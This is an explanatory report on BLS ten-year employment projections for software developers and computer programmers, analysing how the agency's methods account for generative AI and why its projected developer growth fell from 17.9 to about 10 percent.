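# AI and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for software developers and other computer occupations

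## What BLS projects for software developers and computer programmers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year employment projections every year for about 830 occupations. For 2023 to 2033, it projected that software developer jobs would grow by 17.9 percent, from 1,692,100 to 1,995,700. It projected that computer programmer jobs would fall by 9.6 percent and that total employment would grow by 4.0 percent.

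The projected growth for developers is puzzling because AI tools write code. BLS was finalizing the projection in June 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and its economists knew what such tools could do. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) listed developing, testing and documenting code among developers' uses for generative AI and called the effects on the occupation "highly uncertain". BLS has since lowered its projected growth twice, to 15.8 percent for 2024–34 and about 10 percent for 2025–35.

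### The agency and its projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics began writing about job prospects soon after the Second World War, to help veterans return to civilian work. Career guidance is still one of the main uses. According to the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), the press release for the newest figures, students, parents, jobseekers and career counselors consult the projections to see which jobs are in demand. State workforce agencies base their state and local projections on the national ones, and policymakers use both when deciding which training programs to offer and fund.

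BLS's Employment Projections program produces the projections. Most readers see its work in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, BLS's online career guide, which has more than 300 profiles covering about four out of five jobs in the economy. Each profile describes an occupation's duties, pay, typically required education and projected change in employment. In its *Employment Projections Data Overview*, BLS warns that the projections should not be anyone's sole basis for choosing a career.

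BLS calls these figures projections rather than forecasts. They describe what employment would be in ten years if certain stated assumptions held. One assumption is that the economy will be at full employment in the final year, so BLS does not try to predict recessions. Another is that technology will keep changing about as gradually as it has in the past. If the assumptions fail, BLS expects actual employment to differ from its projections.

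This distinction matters when checking a projection later. A recession in 2033 could leave developer employment well short of 1,995,700 without showing that BLS had misjudged the demand for software. But the distinction is little help to a student choosing a degree, who has to act on some expectation about the future and will probably treat 17.9 percent as a forecast.

Each annual set of BLS projections is called a projection cycle and is named by its first and last years. BLS estimates employment in the first year, the base year, from data and projects it only for the last year. It publishes no figures for the years between, according to its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* page. BLS therefore did not project a steady gain of 30,000 developer jobs a year in the 2023–33 cycle, and one or two poor years in the middle of the decade would not by themselves contradict its projection.

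Two surveys come up repeatedly in arguments about these numbers. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS) collects job counts and wages for each occupation from employers. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly household survey in which people describe their own jobs. To build the base-year figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes industry totals mainly from a separate payroll survey, divides them among occupations using OEWS, and adds the number of self-employed workers from the CPS.

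Because of this mixture, a base-year figure will not match the OEWS figure for the same occupation. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, a page that restates BLS data, gives 1,717,800 developer jobs for 2025 in the projections and 1,687,890 in OEWS, which leaves out the self-employed. The gap is under two percent, but that is more than the base-year count of developer jobs grew between the 2023–33 and 2025–35 cycles, so anyone tracking the occupation over a few years should use only one series. The projections also count jobs, not people, so someone with two jobs is counted twice. A part-time job counts the same as a full-time one.

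### Who counts as a developer and who as a programmer

In everyday speech "programmer" and "software developer" mean much the same thing. The federal classification of occupations separates them.

Software developers (occupation 15-1252) work out what users need and design software to meet those needs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Handbook profile, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, lists their typical duties as planning how the parts of a system will work together, drawing models and diagrams that show programmers what code to write, recommending upgrades, and keeping a program working after its release. The profile also covers software quality assurance analysts and testers (15-1253), who plan and run manual and automated tests and report defects.

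Computer programmers (15-1251) write, modify and test code. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* profile, they turn developers' and engineers' designs into instructions a computer can follow, and find and correct the mistakes when a program does not work correctly.

Developers' and programmers' work overlaps, so it is too simple to say that programmers will lose jobs because AI writes code, while developers will gain them because they design software. BLS acknowledges in its profiles that some developers write code themselves and that programmers in some businesses do design work. The job counts suggest that the overlap is large. In 2024 there were about 1,693,800 developer jobs and 121,200 programmer jobs, or fourteen developers for every programmer. If developers only designed software, each programmer would have to turn the designs of fourteen people into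 code. Developers must therefore write a great deal of the country's software, even though BLS describes writing code as "not their primary responsibility".

The projected 9.6 percent fall for programmers applies to a small occupation and is a poor guide to what BLS expects for people who write code in general. Most of them are probably in the category that BLS expects to grow.

### Three projection cycles

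The table gives base-year and final-year employment where BLS published both, with the percentage change. The 2023–33 figures come from Machovec and colleagues, except for the programmer figure, which comes from a BLS list of computer occupations. The 2025–35 programmer figure comes from WageDex, which reproduces it from BLS's tables.

| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
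| Software developers | 1,692,100 to 1,995,700 (+17.9%) | 1,693,800 to 1,961,400 (+15.8%) | 1,717,800 to 1,892,600 (+10.2%) |
| Computer programmers | −9.6% | 121,200 to 113,900 (−6%) | −7.3% |
| All computer occupations | 5,021,800 to 5,608,500 (+11.7%) | 4,985,600 to 5,414,400 (+8.6%) | +6% |
| All occupations | 167.8 million to 174.6 million (+4.0%) | 170.0 million to 175.2 million (+3.1%) | 170.3 million to 176.2 million (+3.5%) |

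BLS now projects about 103,000 fewer developer jobs for 2035 than it previously projected for 2033. The projection is lower because the expected gain over the decade fell by more than two-fifths, from 303,700 jobs to 174,700. The base-year figure rose slightly, by 25,700 jobs.

Between the 2024–34 and 2025–35 cycles, BLS cut projected growth for developers by more than five percentage points, even as it raised projected growth for all occupations from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. A weaker outlook for the whole economy therefore does not explain the latest cut either.

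For 2022–32, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that developer jobs would grow 25.7 percent, to 2,004,900. The cut from 25.7 to 17.9 percent is the largest of the three.

The programmer figures are harder to interpret. The projected decline shrank from 11.2 percent in the 2022–32 cycle to 6 percent in the 2024–34 cycle, but this is not good news for programmers because the later projection starts from a much lower base. BLS put programmer employment at 147,400 in 2022 and expected it to fall to 130,800 by 2032. Its base-year figure for 2024 was 121,200, already below the level projected for 2032. Some of that drop may come from changes in the data. BLS cautions that cycles are not always comparable, because it revises historical data and changes its classifications and procedures.

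Software developers also strongly affect the projection for all computer occupations, which include jobs such as information security analyst and web developer. In the 2023–33 cycle, software developers held about a third of the jobs in this group and accounted for just over half of its projected growth.

In its August 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of a change and to put less weight on precise values. On that advice, the difference between 17.9 and 15.8 percent deserves little attention, but the difference between 17.9 and 10 percent is large enough to matter.

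### How to read the published numbers

People who look up the outlook for developers will find several numbers that appear to conflict. Usually they refer to different groups.

The Handbook's headline growth rate is the most common source of confusion because it combines developers with testers. For 2023–33, BLS projected growth of 17.9 percent for developers and 11.8 percent for testers, for a combined rate of 17 percent. For 2025–35, the rates for developers alone and for the combined group both round to 10 percent, and the rate for testers is 6 percent. The job counts still differ, with 1,905,400 jobs in the combined group in 2025 and 1,717,800 for developers alone.

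A similar problem affects "computer occupations", because BLS's press releases usually report on the wider group of computer *and mathematical* occupations, which includes data scientists, actuaries and statisticians. Some of these are growing very fast, so BLS projects that the wider group will grow 7.3 percent over 2025–35, compared with 6 percent for computer occupations alone.

A fast-growing occupation can add fewer jobs than a larger one that grows more slowly. In the 2024–34 cycle, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of data scientists would grow 33.5 percent, more than twice the rate for developers, adding 82,500 jobs. Developers started from a much larger base, so their slower growth would add 267,700 jobs, the second-largest gain of any occupation.

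The figure most open to misreading is the number of annual openings. For developers and testers together the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year from 2025 to 2035. A reader could easily take that to mean a million new jobs over the decade, when the projected number of new jobs is 185,400. The rest of the openings are replacements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections concepts* factsheet sets out the calculation:

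annual openings = (net change in jobs over the decade + separations over the decade) ÷ 10

Separations are workers who permanently leave the occupation because they retire, otherwise stop working, or move to a different occupation. A developer who becomes an information systems manager counts, since that is a separate occupation, but one who moves to another software company does not. For developers alone, WageDex gives 95,300 openings a year in the 2025–35 cycle, about 82 percent of them to replace workers who leave.

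The number of openings is a weak signal of growth because so many of them are to replace workers who leave. If developer employment did not grow at all between 2025 and 2035, and workers left the occupation at the rate BLS expects, there would still be almost 78,000 openings a year. In the 2024–34 cycle, BLS projected that programmers would lose 7,200 jobs over the decade but still have 5,500 openings a year, all of them replacements.

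The trend in openings is more informative than the level. For developers alone, BLS's projection of annual openings has fallen by 30 percent in three years, from 136,300 in the 2022–32 cycle to 115,200 in the 2024–34 cycle and 95,300 in the newest one. The 2024–34 figure is reproduced on the *National Employment Trends* page of O*NET OnLine, the Department of Labor's occupational information site.

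Developers have lost a large part of their projected growth but kept the same description in the Handbook. BLS described growth of 17.9 percent in the 2023–33 cycle as "much faster than the average for all occupations", and it now uses the same words for the merged group's 10 percent. That average is low, between 3 and 4 percent over a decade in the three cycles in the table. Growth of 17.9 percent over ten years is about 1.7 percent a year, and growth of 10.2 percent is about 1 percent a year.

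## How BLS calculates an occupation's growth and where AI enters

BLS bases its projection of developer jobs on a projection of the whole economy, not just on the past trend in developer employment. It divides the economy into industries and estimates what share of each industry's jobs developers will hold. An occupation's projected growth therefore depends on how fast its industries grow and on whether its share of their jobs rises or falls.

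### From population to industries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the procedure in its Handbook of Methods, a technical manual separate from the career guide. The procedure has six steps, which BLS economists repeat until the results are consistent with one another.

BLS starts by projecting the labor force. It takes the Census Bureau's population projections and estimates what proportion of each group, by age, sex, race and ethnicity, will be working or looking for work. It then adds up the groups to get the number of available workers.

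In the second step, BLS projects the whole economy. It enters the labor force projection into a macroeconomic model licensed from S&P Global, along with assumptions about productivity growth, inflation, energy prices and government policy. The model calculates gross domestic product (GDP) and its main components. It assumes full employment in the final year, meaning that any remaining unemployment comes from people moving between jobs, not from weak demand. The labor force projection and this assumption therefore largely determine total employment before BLS considers any particular occupation.

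In the third step, BLS breaks GDP down into purchases of particular goods and services by consumers, businesses, governments and foreign buyers. In the fourth, it works out how much each industry must produce to supply them. Final purchases alone cannot answer that, because industries also sell to one another. A bank that rents computing capacity to run its accounts is a customer of the hosting industry, although the bank's own customers never buy hosting. BLS accounts for such sales with an input-output model:

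g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

*e* lists final purchases of each commodity, *B* gives the amount of each commodity that an industry uses per dollar of output, and *D* gives the share of each commodity that each industry makes. *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The inverse adds up the inputs, the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. The result, *g*, is the output of each industry.

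In the fifth step, BLS converts output into jobs. For each industry, it uses historical data to estimate how total hours of work depend on output, on wages relative to the price of what the industry sells, and on a trend that represents technological change. It then converts total hours into jobs using a separate estimate of weekly hours. Analysts compare the implied productivity growth with the industry's past growth, and can change the implied figure if they expect technology to alter the pattern.

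### From industries to occupations

In the last step, BLS divides each industry's jobs among occupations. It starts with the industry's staffing pattern, which is the share of jobs each occupation holds and comes mainly from the OEWS employer survey. Its economists then read articles and news stories, interview experts and examine past data to decide which shares will change. BLS calls the reasons it records for these changes utilization factors and sorts them into five types. The examples below come from the BLS list for 2024–34. Some of these occupations have more than one type of factor.

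| Type of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What an industry produces | Training specialists gain share because AI and other new technology increase the need for training |
| Sourcing | Who employs the workers | Network support specialists lose share as companies hand the work to cloud providers |
| Productivity | How an occupation produces its output | Insurance claims adjusters lose share as software and AI automate much of their work |
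| Occupational substitution | Which occupation does a task | Network administrators lose share as other computer workers take over their duties |
| Capital/labor substitution | Whether people or equipment do a task | Compensation managers lose share as specialized software takes over some of their work |

For the same cycle, BLS listed factors that raise developers' share of jobs and lower programmers' share. BLS gives the direction of each change and the reason for it but not its size, so readers cannot tell how many jobs it added or removed because of AI.

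Suppose an industry has 1,000,000 jobs and developers hold 10 percent of them, or 100,000. If BLS projects that the industry will grow 8 percent, to 1,080,000 jobs, and raises the developers' share to 10.5 percent, the projection for developers is 113,400 jobs, an increase of 13.4 percent. If their share stayed at 10 percent, developer jobs would grow 8 percent, the same as the industry.

Shares within an industry must add up to 100 percent, so the other occupations' combined share falls from 90 to 89.5 percent. BLS reviews the resulting changes to catch any it did not intend. It then adds up each occupation's jobs across all industries, plus the self-employed, whom it projects separately.

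The real figures for developers depend heavily on two industries. For 2024–34, BLS projected that employment would grow 19.3 percent at software publishers and 15.8 percent in computer systems design, which includes firms that write custom software for clients. Software publishers employed 10 percent of developers in 2025, and computer systems design employed 29 percent, according to the BLS profile of the occupation. BLS projected much slower growth in the other industries that employ many developers, with 4.4 percent in the management of companies, 3.4 percent in finance and insurance, and none in manufacturing.

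These numbers give a rough estimate of how much growth comes from which industries developers work in. If developers kept a constant share of jobs in every industry, and the 36 percent who work outside these five industries were in industries growing at the average rate of 3.1 percent, developer employment would grow by about 8 percent, compared with the 15.8 percent BLS projected. Even if those other industries grew 8.7 percent, the rate BLS projected for scientific research and development, developer employment would grow by only about 10 percent. BLS must therefore have expected developers to take a noticeably larger share of jobs within their industries, at a time when AI coding tools were already widely used.

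### Where AI could change the result

AI could lower the projection for developers at two points in the calculation. BLS could assume that AI makes an industry's productivity grow faster, so that it needs fewer workers of all kinds for a given output. In the invented example, if the industry's employment grew 2 percent instead of 8, developers would end with 107,100 jobs rather than 113,400. BLS could also assume that AI reduces developers' share of the industry's jobs. With 8 percent industry growth and a share of 9.5 percent, developers would hold 102,600 jobs. That is still more than they started with, because industry growth would offset the lower share unless it fell below about 9.3 percent.

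The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains in the technical note to its August 2026 release that faster productivity growth has no effect on projected employment if it is uniform across industries. If AI let every worker in the country produce 20 percent more, output in the BLS framework would be 20 percent higher and the number of jobs would stay the same, because the size of the labor force determines total employment.

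Productivity gains that differed between industries could change the projections, but BLS says it has no data to estimate the differences. It prefers a scenario in line with the past to adjustments it considers "highly speculative". It has not been completely consistent about this. Machovec and colleagues attributed the slow growth projected for legal services in 2023–33 (1.6 percent, against 4.0 percent for the whole economy) partly to law firms' adoption of AI.

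BLS has been more willing to include the extra demand that AI creates than the future productivity gains. It projects that the computing infrastructure and hosting industry will grow 25.1 percent over 2025–35, adding 120,400 jobs, and cites accelerated AI adoption as one reason. It also expects data centers and other AI infrastructure to raise electricity demand, which supports several of the industries it projects to grow fastest. The extra demand is easier to document than the productivity gains, but including it more fully could make the projections for computer-related industries too high.

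Because BLS assumes full employment, its projected 3.5 percent growth in total employment is not evidence that AI will leave total employment intact. If AI eliminated many jobs in one occupation, then under the BLS framework roughly the same number would appear elsewhere in the economy.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also assumes that technology will change gradually. This still allows for a good deal of automation, since the historical data include decades of it. But BLS accepts that recent AI development could make technology advance faster than it has historically. If it advanced much faster, BLS writes in the technical note, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

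### When BLS adjusts for a new technology

BLS can depart from historical trends for a particular occupation, but it does so conservatively. According to its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS requires "convincing evidence for a change". Machovec and colleagues illustrate this standard with one technology that met it and one that did not.

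Photographic process workers developed film and made prints. In the early 2000s their employment had not yet started to fall in the historical data, but digital cameras were already replacing film cameras and the consequence for film processing was clear. BLS adjusted its models and projected a 23.6 percent decline from 2004 to 2014. Employment actually fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, and reached 9,200 by 2023.

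BLS made no adjustment for truck drivers. Many people in the 2010s expected autonomous vehicles to displace them, but BLS judged that regulation and public safety concerns would delay the vehicles. Employment of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

Machovec and colleagues present both as good judgments, and both were right about the direction of change. But the size of the film-processing error deserves more attention than they give it. The projected 23.6 percent decline would have left about 65,900 jobs in 2014, more than twice the actual number. BLS projected only about a third of the actual decline, even though it recognized the threat early and had unusually clear evidence.

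BLS chose these two cases itself, so they are also a weak test of its rule. For broader evidence that technology changes occupations gradually, BLS refers readers to Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022). Handel took 27 occupations that well-known writing on automation had cited as at risk and compared their actual employment with BLS projections. Their combined employment grew 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than employment overall and close to the 7.8 percent BLS had projected. Handel found little sign that AI and robotics had accelerated job losses.

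The errors for individual occupations were large but partly cancel out in the combined figure. BLS projected that jobs for interpreters and translators would grow 22 percent, and they grew 49 percent. It projected that telemarketing jobs would fall 11 percent, and they fell 51 percent. For computer programmers, it projected a fall of 3 percent, from 426,700 jobs to 414,400, but the actual count in 2018 was 250,300, a fall of 41 percent. Handel noted that offshoring makes it difficult to attribute the programmers' losses to automation, and changes in occupational classification may also affect the comparison. Still, BLS expected declines in film processing, telemarketing and programming, and greatly underestimated all three. The 7.3 percent fall it now projects for programmers could easily be too small as well.

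Neither driverless trucks nor film processing is a close precedent for generative AI. The delays that held back driverless trucks mostly do not apply to coding tools. A trucking company has to buy new vehicles and satisfy safety regulators, while a developer can start using a coding assistant the same day, usually without anyone's permission. Digital cameras removed most of the need for film processing, whereas AI makes software cheaper to produce, and people may respond by wanting more of it.

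Handel's evidence is broader but older. The employment data end in 2019, and the study appeared in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. At that time, Handel could reasonably describe AI-written code as often failing or needing human correction. Coding tools are now far more capable, so the slow effects of earlier AI are weak evidence of how quickly these tools will change employment. Part of the argument still applies. Occupations combine many tasks, and employers need time to reorganize work around a new tool even when individual workers adopt it quickly. That is a reason to expect some delay, but we can't infer from it whether the delay will be two years or ten.

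### The AI exposure categories

In August 2026, BLS added a separate product that rates all 831 occupations in the projections as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure to AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* page, the ratings combine five outside sources. For the three theoretical sources, researchers asked people or language models whether AI could help with the abilities or tasks an occupation requires. In two of these, they asked whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. For the other two sources, researchers matched actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to occupational tasks and activities.

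The five scores use different scales, so BLS converts each one to a percentile rank, the proportion of occupations with a lower score. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ones. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.97 and observed ranks of 0.94 and 0.98 would get medians of 0.90 and 0.96. A clustering algorithm then sorts occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four groups. Where a source did not cover an occupation, which was the case for 211 of the 4,155 ranks, BLS estimated the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broader group.

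Because BLS uses ranks, the categories show only how occupations compare with one another. If AI became twice as useful for every occupation, the ranks would not change. The theoretical ratings are also dated because they are based on AI capabilities available no later than mid-2023. The usage data run into 2025 but may overrepresent early adopters.

BLS states that a category is not a forecast of employment. The ratings do not distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, or measure demand for what the workers produce. TechInformed, a technology news site, gives two examples from the 206 occupations in the very high group. BLS projects that employment will fall 5 percent by 2035 for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for web developers.

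Software developers appear to be in the very high group too. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) puts them first among its well-paid, growing occupations, though it mistakenly describes their 174,700 projected new jobs as openings. Computer programmers very probably belong in the group as well, since they spend even more of their time on the coding tasks that AI can do. If so, BLS projects growth for developers and decline for programmers at the same level of exposure.

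## Why BLS projected more developers and fewer programmers

BLS expected AI to make both developers and programmers more productive. It projected more jobs for developers because it thought demand for their work would rise faster than their productivity. It did not project comparable growth in demand for programmers.

### Cheaper software and the demand for developers

Machovec and colleagues argued in a single paragraph, using information available in June 2024, that developer employment was unlikely to fall. They accepted that AI is well suited to developers' tasks, but said that higher productivity could lower the price of software, so that customers would buy more of it and companies would need more developers. Companies would also need developers to build AI-based products and maintain AI systems. Machovec and colleagues acknowledged that productivity might grow faster than demand, but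 saw "no clear evidence" for this.

That last step is weak, because a lack of evidence that productivity will grow faster than demand does not show that demand will keep up. Machovec and colleagues cite a report by the consultancy Bain & Company on how developers can use AI, but nothing on how much more software customers would buy if it were cheaper. Their argument is also mainly a reason to expect no decline, and does not explain why growth should be 17.9 percent rather than, say, 5 percent.

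In the same article, they reached the opposite conclusion about insurance claims adjusters. AI can estimate a payout from photographs of the damage, so insurers can handle claims with fewer people, and BLS projected a 4.4 percent fall in adjusters' jobs. The difference is plausible, since companies might well commission programs that used to be too expensive, whereas making claims cheaper to process will not lead to many more accidents.

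Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI lets each developer produce *A* times as much software, and the price falls in step, to 1/*A* of what it was. If the elasticity *e* is constant, customers buy *A*^*e* times as much software. Dividing that by output per developer gives the change in employment:

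employment = *A*^*e* ÷ *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table shows the results when productivity rises 50 percent, which cuts the price by a third.

| Elasticity | Software bought | Developer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1.0 | +50% | No change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |

So the same improvement in AI tools could greatly increase the number of developer jobs or seriously reduce it, depending on a number that Machovec and colleagues do not give. That number is also missing from BLS's list of utilization factors and its Handbook profile of developers.

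The formula also depends on buyers getting the full benefit of the higher productivity. They may not, because developers' pay is only part of the cost of software and sellers can keep some of the savings as profit. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of developer jobs would rise 22 percent if the price fell 33 percent, but would fall 10 percent if the price fell only 18 percent. Many developers also write software that their employer never sells. For a bank with its own developers, the relevant price is the cost of a project, and the elasticity depends on how many more projects the bank would approve if each cost less.

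Another condition is that people still have to work on each additional piece of software. If AI could write and maintain a program without a developer, customers could buy far more software without creating any developer jobs. This was a safer assumption in June 2024 than it is now, because coding tools can now do much more of the work on their own.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as companies' need for AI systems. This growth could make up for a low elasticity, but it would have to be large. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a 50 percent rise in productivity, it would have to increase software purchases by 22 percent just to keep developer employment level, and by 44 percent for employment to grow by the 17.9 percent that BLS projected.

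Elasticity can also change over time. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, studied the US cotton textile, steel and car industries in *Automation and Jobs* (2019). In all three, productivity rose for many decades, while employment first grew and later fell. He argues that demand responds strongly to price while a product is expensive and many needs are unmet, and less strongly once people have most of what they want. If the same is true of software, future employment depends partly on how much useful software hasn't been built because it costs too much. That amount could be very large, but we can't infer it from the history of three manufacturing industries.

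### The reasons BLS recorded for each occupation

The table summarizes the utilization factors that the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded for five computer occupations in the 2024–34 cycle.

| Occupation | Share of jobs | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Rises | More devices contain software and connect to the internet; research on AI, robotics, vehicles and other technologies requires new software |
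| Computer programmers | Falls | Automation makes programmers more efficient; other computer occupations take over programming tasks |
| Information security analysts | Rises | Firms respond to more cyberattacks, with a slight offset from automation and AI |
| Database administrators | Falls | Employers automate the tasks and merge them into other roles |
| Computer user support specialists | Falls | Chatbots and other automated tools solve most users' problems |

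Both of the developers' factors are about demand. BLS recorded AI as partly offsetting growth for information security analysts, but it recorded no such offset for developers, even though Machovec and colleagues had described productivity gains for the previous cycle.

BLS also did not record cheaper software as a reason for developers' rising share. That rise comes from connected devices and research, and BLS seems to have used the price argument mainly to justify not subtracting anything for AI. Lower prices could still affect the projection by making the software industries grow faster. But in its overview of the 2024–34 projections, BLS attributes that growth to demand for custom software, cybersecurity, cloud computing and AI systems, and does not mention falling prices.

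BLS economists explain the contrast between developers and programmers more directly in a poster, *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They expect occupations focused on design to generally grow more than those focused on production. They also list AI's "tailwinds" and "headwinds" for computer occupations. The tailwinds include the price argument, demand for AI-integrated tools, and companies' need to improve their computing infrastructure before they can use AI. The main headwinds are that AI is well suited to programming and that workers in other occupations can now use it to do some programming tasks.

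Some activities, including testing, are on both lists. BLS expects AI-assisted code to be less secure, which would increase demand for testing, but it also names testing as a task that AI lets other workers do. BLS has since roughly halved its projected growth for testers.

The distinction between design and production is reasonable, but it can't by itself explain why one occupation would grow and the other shrink. If AI doubled the speed of coding, a programmer who codes all day would produce twice as much, and a developer who spends half the day coding and half on design would produce a third more. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5 for both kinds of work, programmer jobs would fall 29 percent and developer jobs 13 percent. Design work would reduce the loss of developer jobs but not prevent it. Developer employment could grow while programmer employment fell only if demand for the two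 kinds of work differed or developers took over some of the programmers' work, and BLS expects both.

The distinction also depends on AI remaining less useful for design than for coding. BLS does not estimate how much time developers spend on each, or how much AI could speed up design.

### Programmers' decline before generative AI

Most of the decline in programmer employment happened before generative AI tools were widely available, though Fortune (2025) reported that some experts saw dwindling programming jobs as a possible early sign of AI's effect on employment. Programmer employment fell from 426,700 in 2008 to 110,800 in 2025. Almost nine-tenths of that fall had occurred by 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year.

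According to BLS's published counts, programmer employment fell by an average of about 7 percent a year between 2008 and 2022, though reclassification may distort those counts. BLS now projects a fall of about 7 percent over the entire next decade. It would be odd for the decline to slow that much just as AI became good at writing code, unless most of the earlier fall came from reclassification or from changes that are now mostly over.

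Some of the earlier causes were ordinary improvements in programming. In its 2024–34 profile of programmers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes code libraries, which let programmers reuse existing code, and internet-based applications, which work on every type of computer, so programmers no longer have to rewrite them for each one. AI now adds to these causes and to offshoring, so its contribution is hard to isolate.

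The two occupations are also hard to separate. BLS expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to shift to developers, and notes that experienced programmers may become developers. If an employer gives a programmer the title of developer and a few design duties, the statistics could lose a programmer job and gain a developer job even though the person still writes much the same code.

Employers evidently see some difference between developers and programmers. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 35 percent more than the median programmer, though some of the gap may reflect experience or industry. Programmers are at least as skilled with computers. The bureau gave them the highest score of any occupation for use of computers and information technology, 4.7, compared with 4.3 for developers.

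The uncertain boundary affects the programmer projection much more than the developer projection. BLS projects that programmers will lose 8,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035. If employers reclassified 8,100 programmers as developers, that would account for the entire decline but raise developer employment by less than half a percent.

Developers may also absorb work from network and database administrators, according to the reasons BLS gives for those occupations. BLS projects that these two occupations and programmers will together lose 21,400 jobs over 2025–35. Even if all of those jobs became developer jobs, they would make up only about 12 percent of the 174,700 developer jobs BLS expects the economy to add, so most of the projected growth has to come from new demand.

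### How BLS changed its mind about database administrators

Database administrators keep databases running, secure and available to users. Machovec and colleagues applied much the same reasoning to them as to developers. AI could do many of their tasks, including generating code and integrating systems. In a 2024 survey by the software company Redgate, more than half of respondents were using AI to make database management more productive or considering it. But companies needed better data systems before they could make good use of AI, and BLS expected this demand to outweigh the productivity gains. It projected that database administrator jobs would grow 8.2 percent, from 80,500 in 2023 to 87,100 in 2033.

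BLS reversed this projection in the next cycle, published six months after the article. O*NET OnLine lists 78,000 database administrator jobs in 2024 and a projected 77,500 in 2034, a decline of about 1 percent. By then BLS had recorded automation and the merging of tasks into other roles as reasons for database administrators' share to fall. For 2025–35, BLS projects almost no change, from 75,000 jobs to 74,900.

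BLS does not attribute the reversal specifically to AI. In its Handbook profile for 2025–35, *Database Administrators and Architects*, BLS says that cloud computing lets fewer administrators serve more companies. It also expects some administrators to move into other roles, including software development. Machovec and colleagues had cited growing demand for cloud computing as a reason to expect more database administrators. BLS was probably right that cloud computing would grow, but it changed its view of whether that growth would create jobs for administrators.

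The outlook for database architects, who design databases, is much better. BLS projected 10.8 percent growth for them in 2023–33 and still projects 9.4 percent for 2025–35. This fits its distinction between design and production, and it is a reason not to assume that BLS will lower its developer projection as it did the one for database administrators. But BLS had also argued that demand would outweigh productivity for database administrators, and it abandoned that conclusion within a single cycle. The same argument for developers is weak without an estimate of how strongly demand will respond.

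### The unexplained cut to 10 percent

In the material it released with the 2025–35 projections, BLS does not explain why it lowered projected growth for developers from 15.8 to about 10 percent. Its Handbook profile lists only reasons for growth: software for AI, robotics and connected devices, investment in computer security, and the increasing number of products that contain software. BLS gave similar reasons when it projected faster growth.

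The August 2026 press release does not explain the cut either. In it, BLS says AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts, design and media, and that AI and other automation will probably reduce demand for office workers. It mentions computer and mathematical occupations only as benefiting from digital tools and AI. TechInformed used BLS's utilization factors to explain the projected declines for telephone operators, typists and data entry workers, but reported none for developers.

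BLS's changes to its other projections suggest that it revised its view of particular occupations, or of the industries that employ them, rather than becoming more pessimistic about technical work in general. It raised projected growth for professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes computer systems design, from 7.5 to 8.6 percent. Among computer and mathematical occupations, it raised projected growth for data scientists from 33.5 to 34.6 percent and for computer and information research scientists from 19.7 to 21.8 percent, but lowered it for information security analysts from 28.5 to 21.0 percent.

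BLS could have reduced developers' projected share of jobs because it now expects AI to save them more time than it previously assumed, or because newer employer surveys showed their share growing more slowly, whatever the cause. Or it could have lowered its projections for software publishers and computer systems design. Until BLS says which of these happened, the cut is not good evidence that it now believes AI will replace developers.

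The *Monthly Labor Review*, BLS's research journal, may carry a fuller account. BLS said in August 2026 that it would publish an analysis of the new projections late in the year (*Projections Overview Articles*, 2026). The listed authors are Machovec and Rieley, two of the economists who made the original case for projecting more developers (BLS, *Projections Overviews*).

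## Reactions to the projections and the employment data since 2023

By a rough comparison, developer employment grew a little less than half as much from 2023 to 2025 as it would have at a steady rate under the 2023–33 projection. Growth of 1.7 percent a year would have brought employment to about 1,749,000 in 2025. BLS's base-year count for 2025 is 1,717,800, up 1.5 percent in two years.

This is weak evidence against BLS's projections, because BLS projects no figures for the years between a projection's start and end and warns that counts from different cycles may not be comparable. The result also depends on the starting year. BLS's counts rose by 1,700 jobs between 2023 and 2024, then by 24,000 between 2024 and 2025. Interpolating from the 2024–34 projection gives about 1,718,800 developers in 2025, almost exactly the number BLS counted.

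BLS no longer expects developer employment to reach the 1,995,700 it first projected for 2033. Employment would have to grow 1.9 percent a year from 2025 to reach that number, and BLS now projects growth of about 1 percent a year. At that rate, there would be about 1,856,000 developers in 2033, about 140,000 below the original projection.

The programmer projection has done worse. BLS's count for 2025, 110,800, is already below the 113,900 it projected for 2034 just one cycle earlier.

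### How earlier projections turned out

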